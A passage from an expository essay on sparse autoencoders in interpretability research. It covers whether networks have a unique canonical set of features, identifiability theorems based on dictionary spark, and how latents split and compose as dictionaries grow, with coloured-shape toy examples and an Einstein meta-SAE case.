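Smith, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, proposes instead that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. A latent that fires on Arabic text might be detecting only the letters, or it might also be responding to the grammar. It would fire on ordinary Arabic prose in either case, but its response to Persian, which uses a version of the Arabic script, or to Arabic typed in Latin letters could differ. Script and language are cross-cutting ways to sort texts. To find out which one the latent detects, a researcher has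 to examine how the network computes the latent and how later layers use it.

The essay also questions whether everything a network knows has a corresponding feature. AlphaZero, a chess program, may prefer one move to another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, but it may not store the reasons for that preference anywhere. If language models contain tacit knowledge of this kind, a list of features would be incomplete however long it grew. AlphaZero shows that such knowledge is possible, but its designers added the search as an explicit procedure, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights.

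In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith gives most weight to a regress argument. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith considers this regress fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity.

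The regress is less decisive than that, because a defender can say that a feature is one step in a computation and gets its meaning from its causes and effects. A defender who says this avoids the regress but accepts Smith's point about use, so describing a latent in isolation is no longer enough.

Smith also recalls the strong view as "extremely widespread and influential" in the field, though much less so now. This is one participant's impression, and Smith adds that people rarely stated the view explicitly. The survey by Barez and colleagues is consistent with this impression. They treat the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they warn that a direction found for a concept may be only one of several structures that represent it. For instance, a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests may not capture everything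 about how the model represents refusal.

### The argument from cross-cutting categories

Smith's essay does not discuss cross-cutting taxonomies as such, but they suggest a simple argument against a canonical set:

1. People sort the same things by taxonomies that cross-cut.
2. A language model that predicts human writing well encodes several of these taxonomies.
3. A single list of features can follow only one taxonomy.
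4. Therefore any single list omits something that the model encodes, and no list is canonical.

The experiments on foods, animals and trees support the first premise. The second premise is plausible but needs evidence from models, because a model could in principle memorise that spoons burn and that pencils burn without encoding "comes from a tree".

The third premise is false because a dictionary allows several latents to fire at once, whereas a partition puts each object into only one group. Six latents, for "kitchen", "elsewhere", "tree", "ore", "long" and "round", cover all three sortings of the household objects, and the spoon activates three of them. One list can therefore hold all three taxonomies without making any of them a subdivision of another. The ten independent distinctions that took 1,023 splits in a tree need only 20 latents in a list.

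Cross-cutting categories alone therefore don't refute the idea that a network has one correct list of features, because that list could include features from every correct way of sorting the world. But this reply doesn't show that the list is the only good one, and three further facts about a network could make that doubtful.

The network or the SAE might have units for combinations of categories. Eight latents, one for each household object, can describe the same table as the six, and a sparsity penalty can favour them because each object then needs one latent instead of three. Something similar happens with real text, which can be sorted by word or by subject. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics.

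They consider two explanations. The sparsity penalty may have pushed the SAE towards combinations the network does not use, or the network itself may represent them. They think the second is at least partly true, because a combination allows sharper predictions. Suppose "the" doubles the odds that a certain noun comes next, and a physics text triples them. If a one-layer network encodes the two separately, it adds their effects on the noun's score, which multiplies the odds by six. If the odds are really ten times as high after "the" in physics, a feature for the combination can supply the difference. In that case the correct list might have to include "the", "physics" and "the in physics", even though the last looks like a combination of the first two.

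A different problem arises because real categories are seldom as independent as those in the table of household objects. Suppose half of all objects belong in the kitchen, 90% of those are steel, and 90% of the rest are wooden. A direction that encoded only origin (steel or wood) would then predict function (kitchen or not) correctly 90% of the time. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the layer encodes function, and an SAE might return one latent for "steel kitchenware" and treat the wooden spoon as an exception. Olah describes a related case in vision networks, where a probe can find "dog heads" in a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes, before the network has a dog-head detector.

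Which categories a network uses might also depend on context. Murphy and Ross found that people tend not to combine a food's categories unless something encourages them to. If a network behaves similarly, "kitchen utensil" might be active for the spoon in a recipe and "comes from a tree" in an article about forestry. One list can hold both latents, but if a single direction stands for one property in the recipe and another in the article, no fixed label for it is correct. Smith reports a mild version of this in small language models, where latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical task seemed to have a more specific role in the texts that activated them most. If such cases are common, a list would have to give each direction's meaning separately for each kind of context, and whoever writes it would first have to decide which contexts count as the same.

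## When does the mathematics guarantee a unique decomposition?

Even if every direction kept one meaning and each activation were a sum of a few fixed directions, a researcher who had only the activations would still have to find those directions. Hidden quantities are identifiable if the data and stated assumptions determine them uniquely except for their order and scale, which no reconstruction can reveal.

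Without further assumptions, the activations leave the directions almost completely open. Write X for a table with one activation in each column, D for the dictionary and F for the strengths, so that a perfect reconstruction is X = DF. For any invertible matrix M,

DF = (DM)(M⁻¹F)

so the dictionary DM reproduces every activation just as well, with different strengths. A linear autoencoder with no sparsity penalty has exactly this problem, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, point out. Training determines the subspace that the directions span, but any invertible mixture of the directions fits equally well.

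Sparsity removes much of this freedom. Suppose the true directions in a plane are east and north, and every data point lies on one of these two axes. A point three steps east then has one nonzero coordinate. If M rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the same point becomes 2.12 north-east minus 2.12 north-west, so it has two nonzero coordinates. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved a general version of this in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* If an invertible change of coordinates turns every list with at most k nonzero entries into another such list, and k is smaller than the length of the list, then it can only reorder and rescale the entries. This condition covers every combination of up to k nonzero entries, but cross-cutting taxonomies allow only some combinations. For example, an object can be blue and square, but not blue and red all over.

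### Coloured shapes

An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread follows the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in using colours and shapes to contrast two codes. One code has a unit for "green" and a unit for "square", which combine to represent a green square. The other has a separate unit for each combination of colour and shape. The essay treats these as two different sets of features for the same stimuli.

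In a toy example, three colours (blue, red and green) and three shapes (square, circle and triangle) each have a direction of length one at right angles to the other five. Each activation is the sum of one colour direction and one shape direction, and the nine possible activations are equally common.

A dictionary with six latents, one per direction, reconstructs blue + square with two latents at strength 1, so its L0 and L1 are both 2. A dictionary with nine latents, one per pair, needs only one latent. Decoder directions have length one, so this latent has direction (blue + square)/√2 and strength √2, which gives an L0 of 1 and an L1 of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the nine-latent dictionary has the lower loss under either penalty.

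An ordinary SAE encoder can compute the pair latents. For "blue square", it adds the blue and square components of the activation, subtracts 1 and multiplies by √2. A blue square gives √2, a blue circle gives zero, and a red circle gives a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero.

No other dictionary can beat the pairs on L1. The active latents form a path of arrows from the origin to the activation, and L1 is the length of that path. The shortest path is a straight line, which means a single latent that points directly at the activation. (These calculations set the decoder's constant vector to zero. Including it changes the totals but leaves the pairs in first place.)

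Representing p taxonomies of q values each takes either pq separate latents, with an L1 of p, or qᵖ combined latents, with an L1 of √p. For three taxonomies of ten values, that is 30 latents with an L1 of 3, or 1,000 latents with an L1 of 1.73. Mixed schemes are also possible, such as 100 latents for colour and shape together plus ten for size, with an L1 of 2.41. An SAE with tens of thousands of latents has room for all 1,000 combinations. With six taxonomies of ten values there are a million combinations, so it would have room only for some, presumably the common ones.

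When the number of latents is limited, latents for combinations can replace those for rare features. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) describes an SAE with three latents for three features, two of which often occur together while the third is rare. The SAE may use its last latent for the common pair and leave out the rare feature. If the features are orthogonal with strength 1, the rare one occurs alone, and λ is 0.1, this lowers the loss once the common pair is about 16 times as frequent as the rare feature. Till suggested penalising overlap between decoder directions, since the direction for a combination overlaps with the directions of its parts.

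Even a researcher who insists on separate latents for colours and shapes doesn't get a unique answer. Add any vector v to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions:

(blue + v) + (square − v) = blue + square

The activations stay the same, but the directions change by more than order and scale. If v is the direction for "square", the colour latents become "blue square", "red square" and "green square", and the shape latents become "circle instead of square" and "triangle instead of square". The latent for "square" disappears because square is now the default. If v is instead one sixth of the sum of the shape directions minus one sixth of the sum of the colour directions, the direction for "blue" contains a little of every shape and a small negative amount of red and green.

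| Dictionary | Latents | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Colours and shapes, slightly tilted | 6 | 2 | 1.83 |
| Square as the default | 5 | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| Pairs | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

All four dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly. The dictionary with a default shape scores better on L0 than the one with plain colours and shapes, but worse on L1. An SAE with six latents and an L1 penalty would also have a lower loss with the tilted directions than with the directions that generated the data.

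### When the strengths vary

So far every colour and shape has had strength 1. If the strengths vary instead, so that an activation is a × blue + b × square with a and b changing independently, a single "blue square" latent fits only when a equals b. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, it leaves a squared error of 0.5, whereas the separate latents still fit exactly. The shift by v also stops working, because it changes the activation by (a − b)v. The strengths must vary independently because, if a and b always rise and fall together, every blue square lies on the same line and both alternative decompositions remain possible.

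When the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, their directions can be identified geometrically. The blue squares fill part of one plane, and the blue circles fill part of another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction for "blue". Each colour can be identified this way only because the two taxonomies cross-cut, so things of that colour come in more than one shape.

Hillar and Sommer turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that each activation combines at most k directions from a fixed dictionary, and that the dictionary meets a condition on dependence between directions, which is explained in the next part. If the data contain enough examples of every set of k directions, any other dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data with k active latents must match the original, except for the order and scale of its directions. For six directions and k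 = 2, there are 15 sets, and three random examples of each are enough, for a total of 45.

Six of those 15 sets contain two colours or two shapes, which never occur together, so the theorem doesn't cover coloured shapes. A later theorem, from *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016), does cover them. It requires only some of the sets to occur, as long as each direction is the only one shared by all the sets that contain it. "Blue" meets this condition because blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles have only blue in common. A feature that never appears without a more general one, as "labrador" never appears without "dog", fails it. Sixteen activations of each colour–shape pair, all with different ratios of a to b, are then enough, making 144 in total. The result also tolerates small errors in the reconstruction.

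The guarantee depends on a limit to the size of the dictionary. Garfinkle and Hillar note that without one, a dictionary could have an entry for every data point. Their theorem guarantees all six directions if the alternative dictionary has six latents, but only four if it has seven, two if it has eight and none if it has nine. Counting directly gives a stronger guarantee for this example. To drop "square", a dictionary needs three replacements, one in each plane that "square" shares with a colour. It therefore needs at least eight latents to lose one of the original directions, and at least 18 to lose all six.

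That count assumes a cap of two active latents. An L1 penalty still favors extra latents for combinations, even when the strengths vary. For example, reconstructing 1.5 blue + 0.5 square from separate "blue" and "square" latents gives an L1 of 2. If the dictionary also contains a "blue square" latent, 1 unit of "blue" and 0.71 of "blue square" give the same reconstruction with the same L0 of 2, but an L1 of only 1.71.

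The sample sizes in Hillar and Sommer's theorem are also impractically large. Leask and colleagues list an SAE with 98,304 latents, about 44 of which are active at a time, which allows roughly 10¹⁶⁵ possible sets of 44. The theorem's sample sizes are sufficient and may be much larger than necessary, but it doesn't guarantee a unique decomposition for an SAE trained on a few billion activations.

### Spark

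The condition on the dictionary concerns its spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Directions are linearly dependent if some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to zero. The earlier dictionary of east, north and north-east has a spark of 3, because no two of its directions are parallel but north-east is a combination of the other two.

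If the spark is greater than 2k, every activation has at most one description with k or fewer active latents. If an activation had two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. A dictionary with a spark above 2k has no such combination except the one whose coefficients are all zero, so the two descriptions must be the same.

In an n-dimensional space, the spark is at most n + 1, and randomly chosen directions almost always reach this maximum. A random dictionary for a 512-dimensional layer would have a spark of 513, which makes descriptions with up to 256 active latents unique, no matter how many latents the dictionary has.

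Combined latents remove this margin. A dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square" has a spark of at most 3, because blue + square − √2 × "blue square" is zero. Since 3 is greater than 2 but not greater than 4, uniqueness is guaranteed only when a single latent is active. One such triple lowers the spark to 3, even if the other hundred thousand latents are as independent as possible.

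The nine pairs by themselves have a spark of 4, which again guarantees uniqueness only when one latent is active. If the activation for a picture of a blue square and a red circle is the sum of the four color and shape directions, it is identical to the activation for a blue circle and a red square. The dictionary of pairs can describe this activation equally well as either picture, with two latents and the same L1 norm, so no sparsity penalty can determine which description is right. To distinguish the two pictures, a network would have to add something specific to the combination, such as an extra direction for "blue square".

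With such an extra component, the three directions are no longer dependent and the spark may be high again, but this helps little if the component is small. Suppose the network represents a blue square as blue + square plus an extra component of length 0.1. Describing it with "blue" and "square" alone leaves a squared error of 0.01, about half a percent of the activation's squared length. SAEs usually have a larger error than that, so in practice both descriptions remain viable.

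Computing the spark of a large dictionary is NP-hard, as Wang and colleagues note. An easier test uses the largest overlap μ between any two directions, because the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. But in a 512-dimensional layer, a dictionary of many thousands of latents must contain two directions with an overlap of at least 0.044, so this test can guarantee a unique decomposition only when at most 11 latents are active. Shi and colleagues point out that stronger properties of a dictionary can guarantee uniqueness with more active latents.

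Barez and colleagues think high overlap is probably unavoidable in language models, given their complicated structure and correlated features. They describe recent work on fine-tuning a language model together with an SAE while keeping the decoder directions close to orthogonal. This improves identifiability, but the resulting decomposition describes the fine-tuned model and not necessarily the original.

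A low spark signals possible failure but doesn't prove it, because the ambiguous combinations may never occur. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example of a dictionary with six directions that fails the spark condition for k = 2 but, by their theorem, can still be recovered from the data. Conversely, two researchers could agree on the whole dictionary and still disagree about which of its latents are active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, given any encoder, there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some of the inputs.

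### Data that no sparse process generated

The theorems so far assume that a few directions from a true dictionary produced each activation. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) drops this assumption and works out, for arbitrary data, what a dictionary must look like if it minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty.

Dorrell's main condition relates the angle between two latents' directions to how the latents vary together. Latents satisfy it easily if, when one is off, the others can still take their full range of strengths. Cross-cutting properties that vary independently do this. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", are also stable at any angle if at least half of all inputs belong to none of them. This result doesn't cover the coloured shapes, because every input has a colour. The lack of colourless inputs also helps make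 the shift by v possible, since an input with a shape but no colour would reveal the shape's true direction. A latent that fires only when a more general one is active violates the main condition.

Dorrell tested the pairwise form of the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found no violations among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents (14 million pairs). Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code. The condition is therefore not trivial, but it describes how the dictionary fits its training data. If an SAE's latents look like neatly separate categories, the loss may be partly responsible.

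The path argument from the coloured shapes applies to any data if the dictionary is unlimited. Whenever two latents with different directions combine to reconstruct an activation, a single latent in the activation's direction from the decoder's constant vector would lower L1. The optimum therefore has one latent for each ray, meaning each distinct direction in which activations lie from that vector, except that activations very close to the vector need no latent. For the nine shapes with fixed strengths, the rays correspond to the nine colour-shape pairs. If the strengths vary freely, almost every activation has its own ray, so almost every input gets its own latent.

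This counts against the conjecture by Bricken and colleagues that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features. But Dorrell's result concerns the best possible strengths, and an SAE has to compute them with a simple encoder. When a reader raised the same limit in 2024, Till doubted that a one-layer encoder could reach it, because latents for neighbouring directions would probably fire as well. So the limit shows the direction in which the penalty pushes an SAE of realistic size, but not how far the SAE will move that way.

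### What training does to the true variables

A different group of theorems starts from the network itself. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume that a set of true variables z underlies the data, and that an invertible and possibly very complicated function turns z into the input. The correct label depends on z through softmax(Wz), where W is a fixed matrix and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. A network learns to predict the label from the input, and its last step is also a linear map followed by a softmax, as in language models, where the label is the next token. They also assume that training reaches the best possible loss on unlimited data.

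The labels depend on r independent combinations of the variables, where r is the rank of W and may be smaller than the number of variables. The first theorem covers a layer with at least r dimensions, whose activations must equal Az, for some matrix A, plus a component that the final step ignores. The part of the activation that affects the prediction is therefore a linear function of the true variables, however complicated the mapping from z to the input. This supports the linear representation hypothesis under strong assumptions, but the theorem doesn't determine A, so the ambiguity about coordinates remains.

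If the layer has fewer than r dimensions, the best solution is generically nonlinear, and the activations don't recover z even up to a linear mixture. In an experiment with r = 8, Zhou and Klindt compared linear and nonlinear encoders for layers of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 dimensions. The nonlinear encoder did better below eight dimensions, and both reached almost zero excess loss at eight and ten. The proof requires that the variables can take every combination of values in some region, which strictly sparse variables can't, so the theorem doesn't show that superposition of sparse features must be nonlinear.

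Zhou and Klindt then add assumptions under which individual variables become identifiable. In one version, the layer has exactly as many dimensions as there are variables, and the labels depend on all of them. The variables and activations are never negative, and within each class the variables are independent and follow exponential distributions with equal entropy, a measure of spread. All classes are equally common, the total variance within classes is fixed, and training selects the solution with the smallest average squared activation. Under these assumptions, each neuron represents exactly one variable, because mixing two variables in one neuron would add a positive product to the average squared activation.

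In simulations with five variables, some of these assumptions mattered much more than others. With suitable regularisation, the match between neurons and variables reached 0.994, where 1 is perfect. Moderate changes to the shape of the distributions made little difference, but randomly flipping the sign of half the values reduced the match to 0.049.

The version closest to SAEs allows more variables than dimensions. At most k of the variables z are active at once, and the labels depend on z only through a smaller set of r measurements, A\*z, where A\* has a spark above 2k. If the layer has at least r dimensions, the network's own matrix A also has a spark above 2k, so each activation corresponds to exactly one sparse z.

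That last step requires knowing A. As Shi and colleagues stress, recovering variables with a known matrix and finding an unknown matrix are separate problems, and an SAE has to solve the second. In Zhou and Klindt's simulation with 16 variables in eight dimensions, a standard algorithm given the matrix recovered the variables almost perfectly when one, two or three were active at a time. Dictionary learning without the matrix reached an average correlation of about 0.86 when only one variable was active, and did notably worse when more were.

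### The assumption of a true set of variables

Recovery theorems of this kind assume that certain variables generated the data and show that a method can recover them, so they can't establish that such variables exist. Zhou and Klindt call this the largest gap between their theory and real data, and suggest that the existence of a true sparse process may be "a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, likewise advises against treating an SAE as revealing "the" unique set of features.

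Nelson and colleagues respond that, since the true concepts are out of reach, the goal should be consistency between runs. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and strengths. Researchers can measure this agreement, and real runs often differ. Recovering the true concepts requires agreement, but two runs can also agree because they share a bias, as they would if both returned the nine pairs.

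A researcher can establish one kind of uniqueness without assuming that a true process generated the data. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that anyone who has found a dictionary and its strengths can check whether they meet the theorem's conditions. If they do, every other description within the same limits on dictionary size and active latents is essentially the same. The guarantee doesn't cover descriptions outside those limits.

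Whether the nine fixed-strength activations have a unique decomposition depends on how many latents we assume and how many of them are active at a time. With six latents, two active at a time, the shift by v gives infinitely many solutions. With nine latents, one active at a time, Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies, and the nine colour-shape pairs are the only solution. The theorem would still give the pairs if the network's later layers read colour and shape separately, because such a network could produce the same nine activations.

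## Do larger dictionaries approach one final set of features?

Nobody knows how many latents a dictionary for a language model should have, but researchers can train SAEs of increasing size on the same activations and compare them. If there is one final set of features, latents that match features should reappear in every larger dictionary, new latents should match features that the smaller dictionaries missed, and beyond some size, larger dictionaries should add no more features.

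### How one latent became three

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that one latent could split into several as their dictionaries grew, which they called feature splitting. One of their examples was base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In their dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent seemed to fire on every token of base64 strings. In the dictionary of 4,096, three latents together covered those tokens, and in the dictionary of 16,384, many more did.

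One of the three latents fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The distinction helps with prediction because neighbouring digits usually end up in the same token, so a token made of digits tends to be followed by a non-digit. The third latent, which was harder to explain, fired on strings that encode ordinary text. The clue was its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces.

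These latents mix two ways of sorting text, so they don't branch like a simple tree. Letters and digits are kinds of token, while "encodes ordinary text" describes a whole string, which can contain both letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues also followed latents for mathematics and physics from one dictionary to the next and found a structure "more complex than a tree", because latents merged as well as split.

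### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues studied the effect of size more systematically. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the number of latents each time from 768 to 98,304. They also used two published SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Their method, stitching, works because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents. A researcher can add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE probably had that information already, and the sum now includes it twice.

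Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a latent in the larger SAE novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. They chose this threshold by checking which latents reduced the error when added. The best threshold for Gemma was 0.4, so 0.7 is a rule of thumb.

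Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement. When two SAEs of the same size were compared, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the similarity threshold, so chance differences between training runs explain little of this novelty.

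Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller SAE, so Leask and colleagues linked each one to every similar latent there and swapped each linked group as a whole. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. Their effect on the error is less clear, since they write in the main text that it fell on average and in an appendix that it generally rose. Both could be true if a few swaps reduced the error a great deal. Leask and colleagues could turn the SAE with 768 latents step by step into the one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups.

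They conclude from the novel latents that smaller SAEs are incomplete. This is sound, but it isn't evidence against a final set, because we would expect a small dictionary to miss much of one. The error also fell with every doubling, by 18% at first and by 6% between the two largest SAEs. Those shrinking gains could mean the dictionaries are approaching a limit, but they don't show what the limit would contain.

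The linked groups are a bigger problem for a final set. Some latents in the larger SAE were similar to several latents in the smaller one, which suggests composition, the merging of simpler features into one latent. People often confuse composition with splitting because both can look like one latent dividing into several. If "greyhound" and "poodle" replace "dog", each new latent has one parent, and the result fits a tree. If nine latents for colour-shape pairs replace six latents for individual colours and shapes, someone who follows only "blue" also sees it split into several. But "blue square" has two parents, "blue" and "square", and a latent in a tree can have only one.

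### The Einstein latent

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE, to find out what the latents of a large SAE are made of. They used the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and rebuilt each direction from an average of about four. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

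GPT-4o-mini, a language model, wrote descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. To test whether the descriptions fitted together, it was then given descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and had to choose that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The clearest example is a latent for Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents include science and scientists, famous people, German, space and astronomy, and words that begin with a capital E. Occupation, fame, nationality and spelling cross-cut one another. Marie Curie was a famous scientist but not German, Beethoven was a famous German but not a scientist, and "Elephant" shares only the initial. In a tree of categories, Einstein would have to go under one of these, with the others as details.

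Other decompositions are less tidy. The latent for rugby divides into sports, words that begin with R and references to Ireland, among others. The latent for the Android operating system divides into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Californian cities are not part of what Android means, so some of these parts are probably associations rather than components of the concept.

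The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. Much of the larger dictionary therefore consists of combinations of directions that a smaller dictionary already contains.

### Does GPT-2 lack a unit for Einstein?

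The decomposition shows that the latent's direction overlaps with directions for broader properties much more than it would by chance. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's layer, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction. But an overlap in the dictionary doesn't show that the model lacks a separate unit for Einstein.

Suppose the model does have a direction for Einstein, and also activates "scientist", "German" and "famous" whenever it reads about him. The SAE can then use fewer latents by representing the sum of these four directions as a single direction. A meta-SAE would find the three properties that Einstein shares with other people. If the four directions have equal lengths and are at right angles, the shared ones make up three quarters of the sum's squared length, and the direction specific to Einstein makes up the last quarter,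 which would appear only as reconstruction error. The real meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, which is more than enough to include such a direction.

A meta-SAE of this size was very unlikely to have a meta-latent just for Einstein. It has to reconstruct 49,152 directions using about four meta-latents for each, so the average meta-latent is used for about 85 directions. Using one only for Einstein would be a poor use of a limited number of meta-latents. The method is good at finding what directions have in common, but it tends to leave out what is specific to one direction.

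Alternatively, the model may have no such direction. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so a model that associates relativity with Einstein and quanta with Planck must distinguish them in some other way. It could have a direction for each man, or it could use more properties that each shares with other people, such as the first letter of his name. The decoder directions are compatible with either possibility, and choosing between them requires evidence about what later layers respond to.

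An earlier post on the same method, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, does not claim to have found the true atoms of the network's computation. It says it would not be surprising if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size. It also notes that Albert Einstein is arguably more fine-grained than "man" and may sometimes be the better unit. Einstein is one person, but a description of him can be split into parts, which is the same ambiguity as with "dog" and "greyhound".

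### Can training make latents atomic?

One reply to these results is that single latents need not be atomic, as long as small groups of them represent a concept together. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that the main uses of SAEs depend on single latents, because researchers label, steer with and intervene on them one at a time. For example, strengthening the Einstein latent to make a model discuss Einstein may also make it discuss Germany.

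Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to prevent such blends during training. The method alternates between training a main SAE with 20,480 latents and a meta-SAE with 1,800, and it penalizes the main SAE for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5%. Levinson also had a language model use descriptions of the latents to tell real examples from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the scores improved by a similar proportion, but those SAEs had not finished training.

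The improvement is real but small, and the published examples mostly concern ambiguous words. The ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", and the new one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". Separating two meanings of a word differs from dividing one person into a nationality and a profession, and Levinson concedes that Einstein may still be a good use of a latent. Stronger penalties increased the correlations between latents instead of reducing them. Levinson suggests that these penalties force directions apart even where the overlap reflects something real in the data.

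A better definition of the goal might help. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose that latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units", and they derive five requirements from this:

- No two latents should represent the same concept.
- Every relevant concept should have a latent.
- Each latent should represent only one concept.
- No latent should go unused.
- Only a few latents should be active on any one input.

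The first four requirements together amount to a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, so whether a dictionary meets them depends on which concepts are on the list. An SAE with fewer latents than concepts has to omit or combine some concepts, and one with more will have duplicate or unused latents. Zhang and Wang accept that a researcher can check whether latents have single meanings only after fixing the concepts at a stated level of detail. In the coloured shapes example, the six-latent dictionary passes if the concepts are colours and shapes, and the nine-latent dictionary passes if they are colour-shape pairs. Defining "atomic" relative to a chosen list of concepts makes the term precise, which is useful for evaluation, but it means abandoning the idea that the network alone determines the units.

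Zhang and Wang applied the framework to more than 600 SAEs, focusing on dominant latents, which account for a large share of the total activity on an average input. They tested a latent's description by having a language model use it to rank three texts by how strongly the latent fired. Guessing would get the ranking right one time in six. The ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap is small and did not appear in two of the seven SAE designs, but it means that descriptions did slightly worse for the latents that matter most to an explanation. Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, about 1.64 times the average number in the median SAE.

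Some of these duplicates showed a pattern that Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, in which latents with nearly the same decoder direction fire in different contexts. In an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" 316 times and another fired on possessives such as "whose" 57 times. They fired together only seven times, but their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active made the word "aim" more likely in most of the 18 prompts tested. Someone reading the texts these latents fire on would see two different features, but the latents have much the same effect. Zhang and Wang give the hypothetical example of an SAE that divides a direction for colour among several latents, each tied to an unrelated context. Someone using those latents to explain the model would then cite "colour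 in this context" even if the model were using only colour.

### Evidence for a stable core

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case that larger dictionaries approach one final set of features. They assume that atomic features exist and that each activation is the sum of a few of them. They then prove that larger dictionaries, with the right sparsity, recover more of these features, starting with the most common.

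Peng and colleagues give the example of someone with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word, "sidewalktree", would be efficient until the person wanted to mention a tree on its own. That would take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so it is better to have "tree" and "sidewalk" from the start. This argument depends on each thing sometimes appearing without the other. The main theorem therefore requires every feature to sometimes occur without any given other feature, and the strengths of the features to vary. As in Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, this excludes pairs like "labrador" and "dog". Peng and colleagues have a separate theorem for these pairs, which guarantees when the latents fire but not their exact directions.

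The guarantees cover few features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², a dictionary with m latents is guaranteed to recover only on the order of √m features. For 131,072 latents, that is a few hundred, up to a constant factor. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features.

They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. Larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, plus many more narrow ones. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure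 was usually close to zero and never above 15%.

Some broad latents also disappeared and came back. Peng and colleagues tracked a latent for words that begin with "a" and measured how often it fired on words with particular first two letters:

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

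At the middle size, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired in place of the general latent on most of the words (a case of absorption). Each of their directions mixed the general "a" direction with something more specific, and Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. In the largest SAE, the general latent fired on nearly all the words again, alongside specific latents whose directions no longer included the general one.

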